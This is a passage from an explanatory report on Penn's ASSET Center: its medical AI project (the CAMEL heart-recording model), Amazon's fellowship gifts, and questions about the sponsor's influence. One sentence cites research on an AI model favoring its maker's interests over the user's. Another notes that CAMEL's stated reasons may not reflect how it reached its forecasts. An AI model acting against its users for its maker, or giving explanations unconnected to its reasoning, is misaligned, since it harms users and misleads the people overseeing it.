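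Penn announced that the project would focus on breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. "Heart attacks" seems to be a mistake. The federal record specifies cardiac arrest in hospital, in which the heart stops pumping, whereas a heart attack is a blockage of its blood supply. The team's entry in the US register of clinical studies, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safe and Explainable AI* reproduces, describes three models:

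- **Cardiac arrest.** The model should warn that an intensive care patient's heart is about to stop, identify causes that doctors could reverse, and predict whether an electric shock would be appropriate.
- **Breast cancer.** The model should predict death or worsening symptoms in the short term. The team will compare it with a prediction tool that Penn's doctors already use.
- **Sepsis.** The model should predict when a patient needs broad-spectrum antimicrobial drugs. The team will compare it with widely used commercial and open-source models.

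The study is observational and is expected to cover 300,000 patients. It can measure how well the models predict, but testing whether patients do better when doctors use them would require a different kind of study.

Hospital monitors already record the heart's electrical activity continuously, but more than 85% of their alarms are false, according to *Predictive AI for Cardiac Monitoring*, the CAMEL-ECG team's website. The team wants to warn of cardiac arrest minutes to hours ahead, with less than one false alarm per patient every three hours, which would still allow nearly eight a day.

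In a February 2026 paper, Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues presented CAMEL, a language model that reads heart recordings together with text. Earlier models usually accepted only ten seconds of recording. CAMEL can take in many minutes because it converts each second into a unit that the language model handles much like a word. It learned in stages, first to reconstruct short pieces of signal, then to answer questions about them, measure features such as the time between beats, and discuss them in conversation, and finally to forecast.

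CAMEL uses up to ten minutes of normal heart rhythm to predict whether atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two rhythm disorders of the heart's upper chambers, will appear one to ten minutes later. Velingker and colleagues report that it outperformed models trained specifically for the task by 12.4% and other language models for heart recordings by 21.1%. Its forecasts were better with longer recordings and worse for times further ahead.

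Neither disorder is cardiac arrest, but the team also tested CAMEL on 1,000 recordings from Penn's intensive care units that included dangerous rhythms of the lower chambers, which can stop the heart from pumping. CAMEL scored 67.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and the next best model scored 34.1. The test involved recognizing rhythms already in the recording, which gives no advance warning. To work on advance warning, the team plans to use long recordings from 10,000 Penn patients.

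CAMEL also gives reasons for its forecasts, such as a count of early heartbeats. Cardiologists checked the medical features behind these reasons, but another language model, Google's Gemini, wrote the explanations CAMEL learned from. The reasons may therefore have little to do with how CAMEL reached its forecast, as with a chatbot's explanations. Its measurements are more accurate than those of earlier models, so a doctor can at least trust the numbers it cites more. The federal award also calls for worst-case safety guarantees, which CAMEL's benchmark scores don't provide because they are averages.

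## Amazon's fellowships, company partners and growth

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has made four gifts since 2023 to support the center's doctoral students, whose subjects range from robots to databases. The federal grants for medicine instead pay for particular projects.

| Year | Gift | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $700,000 | 10 |
| 2024 | $700,000 | 10 |
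| 2025 | $840,000 | 12 |
| 2026 | $840,000 | 12 |
| Total | $3,080,000 | 44 |

Each gift comes to $70,000 per student, and no student received the money twice. AWS now gives about half as much per year as Alur's medical team receives from the ARPA-H award.

AWS announced the first gift on May 3, 2023, according to *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students* (Fischler, 2023). Penn produced that article with Amazon's research website, and Amazon Science's *Amazon provides gift to 10 Penn engineering PhD students* is nearly identical. *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI* (Pappas, 2024) announced the second gift on April 26, 2024, and *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows* (Pappas, 2026) announced the fourth on April 13, 2026. The third announcement is undated, but Penn calls the recipients its 2025 fellows.

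### How the center chooses fellows

Of the four announcements, only the 2024 one describes how students were selected. Penn's engineering faculty nominated students, and a committee at the center chose ten "with input from the AWS team." Pappas does not say whether AWS ranked the candidates, objected to some of them, or only commented on their research.

Amazon's effect was more visible in 2025. Alur told the ASSET Center that it could fund two more students that year because AWS's Automated Reasoning group had taken an interest. The students were to work on the connection between logical reasoning and AI.

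AWS has its own interest in automated reasoning, the use of software to construct proofs. According to *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), from the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, All Things Distributed, the technology was already moving from research labs into production systems three and a half years earlier, with cloud security as a main use. The post argues that people now also need efficient ways to check the code, decisions and information that AI systems produce.

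### From fairness to agents

The themes in 2023 were guarantees of fairness, privacy, robustness and safety, along with explainability, neurosymbolic learning and human-centered design. Only one of the ten projects involved a large language model.

Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran studied fairness when several classifiers judge the same person, as might happen when someone applies to college and later for a job. Small differences between groups can add up. If 90% of qualified applicants from group A succeed at each of two steps, compared with 80% of equally qualified applicants from group B, then 81% of those in group A get through both steps, compared with 64% in group B, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 17.

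Ziyang Li was developing Scallop, a programming language for neurosymbolic learning. A common exercise in this field is to add two handwritten digits when the training examples give only the total. A neural network reads the digits and an explicit program does the addition. For one pair of images, say the network thinks the left digit is a 3 (probability 0.8) or an 8 (0.2), and the right digit is a 4 (0.9) or a 9 (0.1). The program then works out the probability of each total:

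- **7** can only be 3 + 4, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- **12** can be 3 + 9 or 8 + 4, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.
- **17** can only be 8 + 9, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

If the correct total is 7, training adjusts the network to raise the 0.72, so it assigns a higher probability to the digits being a 3 and a 4. Over many examples, the network learns to recognize digits that nobody labeled. The addition rule stays exact and human-readable.

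By 2026 the emphasis had moved to newer kinds of AI. Alur said that the technology had progressed rapidly and come into much wider use since the fellowships began, creating new problems of trust in agents and in multimodal systems, which combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. He said the 2026 fellows would explore these new directions.

Yao Tang, for example, develops multimodal agents that can plan and operate coding platforms and websites. Marcus Min designs tests of how well AI agents write complex code and prove theorems. Pappas describes only what Tang's agents can do and doesn't mention safety, which is a little odd for a fellowship in trustworthy AI.

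The change is smaller than Alur's explanation suggests, though. Only five of the 12 project descriptions from 2026 mention agents or multimodal data. Seewon Choi, one of Alur's own students, is trying to scale up neurosymbolic learning, with uses in medical decisions. Ryan Chan uses conformal prediction, which Georgy Noarov was already studying as a fellow in 2023, to measure how uncertain a language model is as it reasons. But the project descriptions from 2025 and 2026 no longer mention fairness.

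These descriptions are only a few sentences long, and fellows do not always follow them. Alex Robey's 2023 project covered image recognition that works despite changes in lighting and weather, but that year Robey also published SmoothLLM, the defense against chatbot jailbreaks. Neelay Velingker's 2025 project covered running language models on consumer devices. A year later, Velingker was lead author of the paper on CAMEL, the model that reads heart recordings.

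### What other companies can pay for

Other companies can join the center as affiliates. The ASSET Center's *Industry Affiliates* lists an annual fee of $20,000, or $2,000 for early-stage start-ups. Members hear about results early and can attend the weekly seminar, reading groups and a yearly industry day. The center also acknowledges members on its website, and they get to know students they may want to hire. The Penn Center for Innovation, which helped Alur design the program, wanted the partnerships to help commercialize the center's ideas.

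Companies pay extra to fund research, typically $100,000 to support one doctoral student for a year. AWS pays less than that per student. A company can choose from professors' proposals, or bring its own problem and ask the center to look for interested professors and students. It can also make an unrestricted gift.

Affiliates can also mentor undergraduate and master's projects, and their researchers can join doctoral thesis committees as outside members. A thesis committee judges whether a student has earned the degree, so a company researcher on it has some power over the student as well as a say in the topic. But an outside member is only one of several members, and may know the subject better than anyone else on the committee.

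AWS is the only company the center thanks by name on its affiliates page. The page doesn't list the program's members or give total fees, so it is hard to tell how much the program has grown beyond Amazon.

### Independence from Amazon

AWS sells AI services and benefits when customers trust them. The company and the public often have the same interest, since both gain from AI that makes fewer mistakes. Their interests diverge when research finds that people should not trust a product or should use it less.

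If a sponsor has a say in who gets a fellowship, it can influence a center without suppressing such findings, by favoring students who work on other questions. This is hard to detect from outside because Penn announces only the winners.

Penn identified Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two professors who advise fellows, as Amazon Scholars in 2023 and 2024. Amazon Scholars work with the company part-time or during sabbaticals and keep their university posts, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars*. Kearns, Roth or both have advised six of the 44 fellows. In September 2025, Kearns wrote an article for Amazon Science about open scientific questions in agentic AI, according to the *Weekly Media Update* (2025) of Penn's Warren Center. A few months later, Alur named agents as a new direction for the fellowships, though most of the field was interested in agents by then.

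Pappas said AWS gave the money with the "sole intention" of supporting research that advances responsible AI. Stefano Soatto, an AWS vice president, argued that the company can show academics difficult problems that few people have explored, and that students and professors then share what they learn with the open research community. Alur said the gift could help close a "trust gap" between AI developers and skeptical users, so that society can realize the technology's potential.

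Alur's wording would suit an AI vendor because it presents skepticism mainly as an obstacle. If the center's aim is deserved trust, some skeptics may be right, and proving them right could reduce the sponsor's sales.

Penn's general rules offer some protection. Under the University of Pennsylvania's gift policy (2003), a gift must be voluntary and irrevocable, and the donor may receive no more than an "insubstantial" private benefit in return. Penn administers gifts separately from sponsored research. In its guidelines on sponsored research, Penn also promises to maintain an environment of "unrestricted scholarship and freedom of inquiry". A separate policy, the University of Pennsylvania's *III.F. Policy on Conflicts of Interest Related to Research* (2017), covers professors' outside work, but Penn did not say in the fellowship announcements how it handles the Amazon Scholars.

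The announcements also don't include the terms of the gifts, such as who owns the results or whether AWS sees papers before publication. According to Boston University's *Funding Opportunity*, the Amazon Research Awards, a separate program, are unrestricted gifts to universities. It adds that Amazon keeps no intellectual property rights and encourages recipients to publish their findings and release their code. The ASSET gifts may well work the same way, but neither Penn nor Amazon confirmed this when announcing them.

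The research itself is mildly reassuring about Amazon's influence. Roth and Natalie Collina, a fellow in 2023, were among the researchers who studied what happens when an AI model favors its maker's interests over the user's. Their connections to Amazon did not keep them from studying this subject, which is awkward for any company that sells AI. However, their solution is competition between models, which a large vendor can accept more easily than a call for regulation. Robey and Velingker also changed subjects, which suggests that AWS does not hold students to their original topics.

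The two extra places in 2025 are harder to judge. AWS paid for them because it wanted more research on logical reasoning, which is some influence. But Alur already specialized in proofs and probably would have chosen this work anyway. The shift away from fairness could reflect AWS's preferences or what students wanted to work on after ChatGPT. Penn could settle many of these doubts by publishing the terms of the gifts and explaining AWS's role in the selection.

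### Members and partners

Pappas reported in November 2023 that the center had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students. Penn did not update these totals when it announced the later fellowships, but the lists of fellows roughly indicate how many people take part. Thirty faculty members have advised at least one fellow, 14 of them in the first year. The first ten fellows were all engineering students, while the 2026 group includes Jiuyao Lu, a statistics student at the Wharton School.

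The leadership has been stable. In August 2026 the ASSET Center still listed Alur as director, with Marian Bechtel-Prabakaran as manager.

Some early fellows have taken academic jobs. The ASSET Center's *ASSET Alumni* lists Robey and Stephen Mell, both 2023 fellows, as postdoctoral researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ira Globus-Harris, a 2024 fellow, as an assistant research professor at Cornell. The list covers only a few former fellows, so it cannot show how many joined Amazon or its competitors.

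Penn Engineering also joined the AI Alliance, a network of companies, universities and other institutions that promotes responsible AI and open models. It announced its membership on February 8, 2024, two months after the alliance began. Other members included IBM, Intel and Uber. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that the school would take part in working groups on AI safety and trust tools and on policy advocacy. Although the whole school joined, Alur linked the membership to ASSET's work, describing a "trust gap" in almost the same words he used when he thanked AWS that April.

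### Amy Gutmann Hall and the events there

By January 2025 the ASSET Center was scheduling events in Room 414 of Amy Gutmann Hall, which Penn had expected to finish in 2024. Bastani, who worked on the glaucoma project, lists an office on the building's sixth floor. In August 2026 the center's website still gave its mailing address as 3330 Walnut Street. The center's events and at least some of its members have moved, but its administrative office may still be at the old address.

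The center runs a weekly seminar at noon during the academic year, often with outside speakers. In November 2025, Penn Engineering listed a talk called "Testing AI's Implicit World Models", about how to tell whether a model understands the world well enough to be reliable in new situations. Penn AI listed Yuanyuan Shi of the University of California, San Diego, as the speaker for February 25, 2026.

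Larger meetings became more frequent in 2025. The ASSET Center's notice for a February seminar, *Sarah Wiegreffe (Ai2)*, lists the National Science Foundation workshop on the science of safe AI as the next event. The center's events menu also included that year's NeuS, a conference on neurosymbolic systems.

On September 19, 2025, the center and four other Penn groups held a day of talks and posters for anyone at the university interested in AI. Penn Engineering's *AI Research Mixer 2025* lists Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research, who earned her doctorate at Penn, as the keynote speaker. The day included 13 faculty talks and more than 30 posters, according to the following week's *Weekly Media Update* (2025).

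AWS has a more prominent place in the program for the AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium, which the ASSET Center scheduled for a full day on September 11, 2026, in the auditorium of Amy Gutmann Hall. Byron Cook, a vice president at AWS, was to give the keynote, and Lingbo Mo, an applied scientist there, was to speak later. Together they were allotted an hour and a half of the five and a half hours of talks, with the rest split equally between Penn professors and AWS fellows, at two hours per group. The program also included two poster sessions, one for the fellows and one open to any student or postdoctoral researcher. Neither Penn nor AWS seems to have published an account of the symposium afterward, so whether it took place as planned is unconfirmed.
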